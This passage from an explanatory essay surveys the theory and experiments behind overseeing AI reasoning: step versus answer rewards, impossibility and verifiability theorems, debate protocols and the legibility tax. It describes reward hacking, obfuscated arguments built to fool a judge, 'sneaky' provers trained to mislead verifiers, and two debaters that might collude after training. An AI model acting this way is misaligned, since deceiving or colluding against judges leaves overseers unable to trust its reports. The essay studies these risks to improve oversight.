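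Rewarding both steps and answers can improve training, but it no longer restricts the model to endorsed reasoning. Suppose the steps and the answer each count for half the reward. The egg solution with two cancelling mistakes gets 0 for its steps and 1 for its answer, or 0.5 overall. A solution that correctly finds 36 eggs but then writes 36 − 4 = 31 gets 0.5 for its steps and 0 for its answer, or 0.25 overall. Training would favour the first solution, even though both of its steps are wrong.

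A proof cannot be graded by its final answer alone, because the question usually states the conclusion. The model can instead write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can check that every step follows. An outcome reward can then be given only if the whole proof passes. Passing this check does not ensure that a person could follow the proof, or that the formal statement means what its author intended.

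If a proof is in ordinary language, a person or another model has to read it. Human readers are slow, and training against a model that reads proofs raises DeepSeek's worry about learned graders again, because a proof that merely looks convincing may earn as much reward as a valid one.

### How much more data do outcomes require?

Theorists have studied how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward. In their standard model, a task has *H* steps, each step earns some reward, and the goal is to maximize the total. The learner sees the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

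Jia and colleagues considered a learner with a fixed set of past attempts. It finds the step rewards that best explain the recorded totals, then trains as if it had observed those step rewards. Errors in the step rewards can cancel in one total, but data on different combinations of steps expose them. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crossroads by route A or B and leaves by route C or D. If the learner rates A 5 points too high and C 5 points too low, its total for A followed by C is right, but its total for B followed by C is 5 points too low.

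They proved that, with good coverage, learning from totals takes at most polynomially more data in *H* than learning from step rewards. Good coverage means that the past attempts include, often enough, every action in every situation that matters, but they don't have to include whole sequences of good actions. If a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the past attempts chose between them by coin flips, each option appears in about half the attempts, while a particular sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one in a million.

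The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards are among those the learner considers, and that the current situation contains everything relevant to the future. The second assumption is a problem for language models because the situation at each token is the entire text so far, so two solutions that differ in a single word never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that good coverage of single actions then requires good coverage of whole texts, which may take exponentially more data. So the theorem does not explain why answer rewards worked so well for R1-Zero.

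Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data is needed. For a task of *H* steps, a learner given only total rewards needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² attempts in the worst case to come within ε of the best possible total. The corresponding lower limit for a learner given step rewards is *H*³/ε². Ignoring constants, a 20-step task could therefore require about 20 times as much data without step rewards. This can happen even if the learner has an exact model of where each action leads, because combining 20 step rewards into one total discards information.

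Seeing the reasoning steps can help a learner even when no one grades them. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when learners imitate complete chains of reasoning, the number of examples they need does not depend on the length of the chain, provided the rule for producing the next step comes from a class with a finite VC dimension. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for learners that receive examples one at a time.

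### When a total hides the steps

The extra data can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the outcome is not a simple sum. Ren and Xie considered tasks that succeed only if every step does. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only if all of them are in the right position. If each switch is graded, one attempt reveals the combination, because a wrong switch has only one other position. A random attempt opens the lock about once in a million tries, so if only outcomes are graded, 100,000 recorded attempts have only a 9 percent chance of including a success. Ren and Xie proved that a learner with a fixed set of attempts may need on the order of 2ᴴ of them for a task with H steps, even if the attempts cover each individual step well.

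Mathematics problems have much the same structure, but a language model does not start by guessing at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time, about 12 percent of its solutions are entirely correct, or roughly 2 in a group of 16, which is enough for it to learn from answer rewards. R1-Zero started in a similar position, solving 15.6 percent of the AIME problems. At 50 percent per step, nearly every group would contain only failures. A formal proof also fails if any step does, but its checker can usually identify the failed step, so the developer gets some step feedback without extra work.

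*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast for learners that choose their own attempts. Such a learner does almost as well with total rewards as with step rewards if a single dataset could adequately cover everything the policies under consideration might do. The paper also gives a two-step problem in which this condition fails and the difference is exponential.

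In this problem, the learner has to find a hidden direction in a space with *d* dimensions. The closer its guess is to that direction, the more the first step earns and the less the second step earns, by the same amount. A guess with an alignment of 0.5 earns 1/2 and then 1/6, while one with an alignment of −0.5 earns 1/6 and then 1/2. Every guess totals 2/3 except the right one, which earns slightly more. A learner that sees the reward for each step can tell whether its guesses are getting closer, and needs on the order of *d*²/ε² attempts. A learner that sees only the total has to try the directions more or less one by one, and the construction allows about 640 million of them when *d* is 100.

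Neither exponential result depends on P ≠ NP, because the learner lacks information that no amount of computing power could supply. But both results concern the worst case, and the hidden-direction problem was designed to make the two rewards cancel.

In all these comparisons of graded attempts, the step rewards are accurate and determine the outcome. A learner that sees them can compute the outcome, so having step rewards instead of outcome rewards is never a disadvantage. The theorems therefore measure what a developer loses by grading only answers. The polynomial results mean that this loss is often manageable, so a competitor who ignores the steps may not fall far behind, but the exponential results show that good step grades can make an otherwise intractable problem easy.

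None of them proves that restricting a model to endorsed steps reduces its capability. The restriction would reduce capability if the overseer rejected good steps or could not recognize them, as with the warehouse agent's one working plan in a hundred. The experiments do not establish a general loss either. Step feedback improved reasoning and the choice of answers in two studies, while DeepSeek abandoned it after early failures and succeeded without it. For problems with checkable answers, any capability gap seems to depend on the quality and cost of the step grades, both of which engineering can improve.

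### Tasks without a checkable answer

Many tasks have no answer key. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They report an early result in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by agents based on leading models. One would expect such a gap if training on checkable answers had driven much of the recent progress, but open-ended tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the gap does not show that the training method caused it.

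Part of the gap may come from how people measure progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. Finer measurement showed that an apparently sudden new ability was part of a steady trend. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a paper might miss the same kind of gradual improvement.

For general questions, DeepSeek trained R1 with a learned reward model instead of rules. The reward model predicted which of two responses another model would prefer. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It could not optimize this reward for long, even though it had not restricted itself to approved reasoning.

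As with long-range forecasting, a developer may lose little on such tasks by giving up outcome reward. Step grades could replace it if experts can tell a sound experiment or a promising line of argument from a bad one before the project is finished. But research rarely divides into steps as neatly as an arithmetic word problem does, so DeepSeek's difficulty in defining and judging a step is likely to be greatest in research.

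## Requiring that a system's work can be checked

When reasoning steps are hard to grade, a developer could let the system choose its method and require only that it never give a wrong answer, or that it support each answer with work that a weaker checker can verify. The system must abstain when it can't meet that standard. An unrestricted system may guess, so the capability gap is the set of questions that the unrestricted system would answer correctly and the restricted system leaves unanswered.

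### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. By their definitions, a system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may reply "don't know" to any question. It is trusted if people assume, for whatever reason, that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A system that is never wrong, and that people assume is never wrong, must therefore leave open some questions that its users can settle.

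Suppose a system judges whether programs always finish. We write a program, G, that runs the system on G itself. If the system outputs "always finishes", G loops forever. If it outputs anything else, G stops at once.

The reply "always finishes" would be wrong, because G would then loop forever. The reply "does not always finish" would also be wrong, because G would then stop. An accurate system therefore has to reply "don't know", after which G stops. Users who trust the system can follow this argument and correctly conclude that G always finishes, but the system can never give that answer.

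This version assumes that the system always replies and gives the same reply to the same input. In the full proof, G checks a written record of the system's computation instead of running the system, so the theorem also covers systems that answer at random or don't always finish.

The users succeed because G doesn't consult them, not because they reason better. A program that did consult one of them would put her in the same position as the system. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. The users' proof also depends on their trust in the system, and if the system is in fact sometimes wrong, G may loop forever. Training a new system to answer correctly about G doesn't remove the problem, because someone can then write another program that consults the new system.

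### What this costs in practice

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning, checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. One such network maps the steps of a program that consults the system. If it has a trillion points, the system may have to run for almost a trillion steps or reply "don't know", although a person has a short proof that no route exists. All the unanswerable cases in the paper depend on the system's own replies, and they acknowledge that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

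Such cases can arise naturally when people act on an answer. Suppose an electricity company will run short tomorrow unless it buys extra gas. It will buy the gas unless its system certifies that there will be no shortage. If the system certifies no shortage, the company buys nothing and runs short. If the system predicts a shortage, the company buys the gas and there is none. An accurate system therefore has to abstain. The company then buys the gas, so its staff can work out that there will be no shortage.

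The company can avoid the problem by asking whether it would run short if it bought no extra gas. The answer doesn't depend on the system's reply, so the system can give it. In this case, at least, requiring accuracy doesn't make the system less useful once the company has found the right question.

The paper also considers systems that may sometimes be wrong. The probability that such a system answers "halts" must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability that the program halts, unless the system never gives that answer. The new trick program asks the system many times whether the program itself will halt. It loops forever if more than half of the answers are "halts", and stops otherwise. If the system answers "halts" 90 percent of the time, the program almost never halts. If the system answers "halts" 30 percent of the time, the program almost always halts. The system can meet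 the requirement only by never answering "halts", although the program then halts with probability at least 99 percent.

This requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, so she can still be badly wrong about one unusual day. Similarly, a system could get the trick program wrong and remain well calibrated overall.

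### "No method verifies every program"

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes from this and related theorems that certifiable safety and generality "cannot be jointly maximised".

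Rice's theorem shows that no method can verify every program, but it leaves open the possibility that some capable programs can be verified. Ruling that out would require a proof that no method can verify any sufficiently capable program. A developer doesn't need a method that works on every program, because she can choose a program she knows how to verify, or write the program and its proof together.

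For example, the electricity company could add a line of code that replaces any forecast above 50 gigawatts with 50. Anyone who reads that line can verify that the company will never receive a higher forecast, even if a network with a trillion parameters produces the forecasts. The guarantee is modest, since the planner could still do harm below the limit. But it holds however capable the program is, so capability alone does not make verification impossible.

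Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can verify a single fixed system on finite hardware, but notes that the search may be hopelessly long. In the worst case, verification is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. Gumbau Mezquita also states that, if P ≠ PSPACE, no method can solve some cases in less than exponential time. That doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many running times fall between polynomial and exponential.

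The paper's main claim about self-modification, that for a broad class of modification rules no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification, is also too strong. One of the paper's own examples is a counterexample. In that example, a system is safe if it returns an output for every input, and each modification keeps the output for input 0 and removes all the others. Every safe system becomes unsafe after its next modification, so an algorithm that always answers "no" gives the correct answer for all of them.

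For some other rules, no such algorithm exists. But the developer can also choose the rule. She could allow a change only if the system attaches a formal proof that the new version is safe, and have a simple program check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, known as proof-carrying code, and notes that it prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The capability lost depends on how many useful actions have manageable proofs, which can't be determined from the undecidability theorems.

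The paper also argues that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, because a weaker one sees only part of the system's behaviour. This is true of a supervisor that only observes outputs on a limited set of inputs. But a supervisor that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "return 0" knows its output for every input.

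### How much longer verifiable programs can be

A developer who uses only programs from a class she can verify may need much longer programs. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for classes of programs that always finish, there is no computable limit on how much longer. For any computable function *f*, some task has an ordinary program of length *n*, while every program for it in the restricted class is longer than *f*(*n*).

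Suppose we have a restricted programming language in which every program finishes, and an ordinary program of 10,000 bits that can run programs written in it. Suppose also that the restricted programs of up to a trillion bits are numbered. The task is to take a number *x*, run the *x*th of these programs on *x*, and return 1 if the program returns 0. If it returns anything else, or if there is no *x*th program, the task is to return 0.

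An ordinary program for this task needs the 10,000 bits, a few instructions and the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits. It might be 11,000 bits long, and it always finishes. But no restricted program of up to a trillion bits performs the task, because the *x*th one gives the wrong result for *x*. A longer restricted program can perform it by storing a table of the nonzero answers, since there are only finitely many. The shortest restricted program is therefore at least 90 million times as long as the ordinary one. Replacing a trillion with a far larger number lengthens the ordinary program only slightly, so we can make the ratio as large as we like.

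Blum's theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP, and no engineering can remove this gap for a fixed class. In practice, though, a developer can easily make sure that a program finishes by adding a counter that stops it after a quadrillion steps. The counter might take a few hundred bits. The program for Blum's task would then give the same answers as before on inputs where it finished in time, and stop without an answer on the rest. The developer would lose only answers that took too long to be useful.

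No check for safety is as general as a program's count of its own steps, because a program can't measure harm unless somebody has specified what harm is.

### How much people and systems have to communicate

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi studied how much communication such a specification requires. In his model, *N* participants, who may be people or AI systems, start with different beliefs about *M* objectives. They exchange messages until, with high probability, they agree on every objective to within a margin ε. He proved that in the worst case they need on the order of

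*M* *N*² log(1/ε) bits,

however they communicate and however much computing power they have.

This bound is small for moderate numbers of objectives and participants. With 10 objectives, 5 participants and a margin of one in a thousand, it is about 2,500 bits, or a few lines of text, ignoring constant factors. It becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives is enormous, as it would be if every possible situation needed its own objective.

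Under further assumptions about how the participants communicate, the requirement rises to about *M* *N*² *D* bits, where *D* is the number of situations that the objectives may distinguish. If situations are described by thirty yes-or-no facts, *D* is about a billion, and the same participants would need roughly 270 billion bits. If the participants have limited computing power and learn by sampling situations, their work can grow exponentially with *D* when rare situations matter.

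These are worst cases, in which an objective may treat every situation differently. An objective that depends on only 3 of the 30 facts distinguishes 8 situations instead of a billion. Nayebi therefore recommends choosing a small set of objectives and focusing on the situations where safety is at stake.

A reader of Nayebi's work objected that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, from which a model could learn most of what people value. Developers would then only have to point to the right part of what the model had learned. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the participants communicate the bits, and the reader answered that some bits are much easier to communicate than others. The reader's point is the important one for the capability gap, because the developer of an unrestricted system trains on the same text, so only the communication a benign system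 needs beyond that training adds to the gap.

### Debate before a weak judge

People can state some requirements precisely but cannot check whether a system has met them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate the answer to a question in front of a human judge. They proved that, if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE.

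Suppose debater A claims that a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps and 1,000 bits of memory ends in "yes". A states what the memory contains halfway through, and debater B chooses which half to examine. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error. A then states what the memory contains in the middle of the chosen half, and so on. After 100 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it, having read only about 100,000 bits. If A is honest, every half that B can choose is correct, so A wins.

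Finding a policy with no bad input, the problem that Opt could not solve directly, is in PSPACE. In a debate, A names a policy, B names an input, and the judge runs the policy once on that input. If the policy has a bad input, an optimal B will find it.

Shamir (1992) proved that a single system can also convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem by answering a series of questions. But his method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this and similar results fail if the computation can consult a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, because nobody can write down the program a lawyer follows when deciding whether a clause is fair. The debate result still holds, because the judge can put the last disputed question to the lawyer.

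### When nobody can find the flaw

Optimal play is a strong assumption. To know what the memory contains after 2⁹⁹ steps, an honest debater may have to carry out all those steps. A dishonest debater could use this to make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find.

Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, and A claims that *x* is prime. A divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B knows from a quick test that *x* is not prime, but the judge doesn't understand that test. To win, B has to pick the one range where A's claim is false. That would mean finding a factor of *x*, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, so B has to guess and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A can make this argument without knowing where the factor is.

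Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring more of the honest side. In their protocol, A writes out a complete argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, B points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that part. B can find a mistake by going through the argument, so both debaters need little more computation than it takes to work through the problem. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The debaters and the judge can question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder for a debater to change its answers partway through.

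A similar version handles uncertain judgements. Suppose A reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. A has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75 percent. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if close to 75 percent of them agree.

The number of ratings needed grows with *K*², where *K* limits how sensitive the conclusion is to the judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. In the worst case, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then saves nothing. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem shows that the number of ratings need not grow with the length of the argument, but that number can still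 be too large to be practical.

The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and it doesn't cover human judges who are reliably wrong about certain questions. After training, no human takes part, and the user trusts A's answer unless B objects. If A and B were both planners with the same goal, they could argue honestly throughout training and let each other's errors pass afterward. The theorem proves that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but it doesn't prove that training produces one.

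### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Some answers have no complete argument short enough for a person to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol for debates that repeatedly break a problem into parts. A, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones. B, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to name the false one. A can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

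In the example with the primes, B could estimate a 99.9 percent chance that each of the 1,000 ranges contains no factor. A can't gain by disputing any particular estimate, because A doesn't know where the factor is. The argument works only if all 1,000 claims are true, so these small doubts are enough for B to defeat it honestly without finding a factor.

But the same doubts could defeat a sound argument with 1,000 necessary steps if B couldn't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The result therefore requires stability, which roughly means that arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the conclusion. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that when an argument is stable, an honest debater needs about as much computing power as the opponent. According to the paper, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If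 an argument is unstable, the protocol still discourages dishonesty, but the user may not get a true answer.

Beth Barnes, who with Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Her caution seems justified, because nobody has shown how often the arguments people need are stable.

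### Checking without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate also requires two equally able systems with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They therefore looked for ways to check a single system whose work depends on human judgement or on a large database.

No such method can work for every computation. If an answer depends on each of a million human judgements that follow no pattern, a system could falsify any one of them, so a checker would have to repeat them all. As with the factory's million questions, the checker lacks information that more computing power would not supply.

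The checker can do much better if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. Suppose a system reviews a long contract using 100,000 judgements, and its conclusion would stay the same if up to 1 percent of them changed. To support a false conclusion, the system has to falsify more than 1,000 judgements. A person who checks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false judgement. Chen and colleagues' protocols add the difficult part, ensuring that the system can't change its list of judgements during the check and that its conclusion follows from them.

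They also give a protocol that needs only one query if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, because the structure of such a function lets the checker verify many values together. A developer can convert a fixed database into this form, but nobody knows how to do so for a lawyer's judgement.

Tolerance for a few errors plays the same role here as stability in prover-estimator debate and a small *K* in doubly-efficient debate. All three results apply only to conclusions that a single wrong judgement couldn't overturn. Developers can often make conclusions more tolerant of errors, for example by having three people answer each question independently. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. This triples the number of judgements, but it turns part of the gap into an engineering gap. It doesn't help when the conclusion depends on a single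 detail, such as a misplaced comma in a contract.

### The legibility tax

The theorems show what a checker could verify in principle. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much capability a language model loses when its work is made easier to check. The OpenAI team first trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

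The team then trained models against each other. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest solutions, so it learned to recognize the sneaky prover's misleading solutions.

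Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60 percent and 80 percent, respectively, and this loss of 20 percentage points is the "legibility tax".

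The results depended on the verifier's size. In the main experiments, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak. When the two were equally large, the prover was strong but people found its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size too easily. They had not tuned every setting, so better training might reduce the loss in capability. Their method also needs problems with known answers, and they tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems.

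Newer models do not show a simple trade-off between accuracy and checkable reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models progressively longer openings from each piece and recorded how often those models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker ones less, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness, and the third most accurate ranked first. The study measured how well reasoning helps a weaker model finish a problem, which is different from how well it helps a person find a mistake.

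### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues thought their design might exaggerate the tax, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing to a smaller verifier, but it lost reward for making a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers, and these solutions helped train the verifier.

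| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with joint training probably overstates the benefit, because the jointly trained model had no space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score. They used a small model from 2023. The translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but the study did not test whether people found them easier to check.

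The translator removes the tax only if it can find a good justification for the solver's answer. Suppose the solver is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the translator produces a solution that the verifier accepts for 65 of those 80. A user who acts only on accepted answers loses 15 correct ones, even though the translated answers are as accurate as the solver's. Kim and Lee's accuracy figures do not include that loss. The loss is likely to be small for school mathematics, where nearly every correct answer has a short explanation, and larger for problems whose only known solutions are long or hard to follow.
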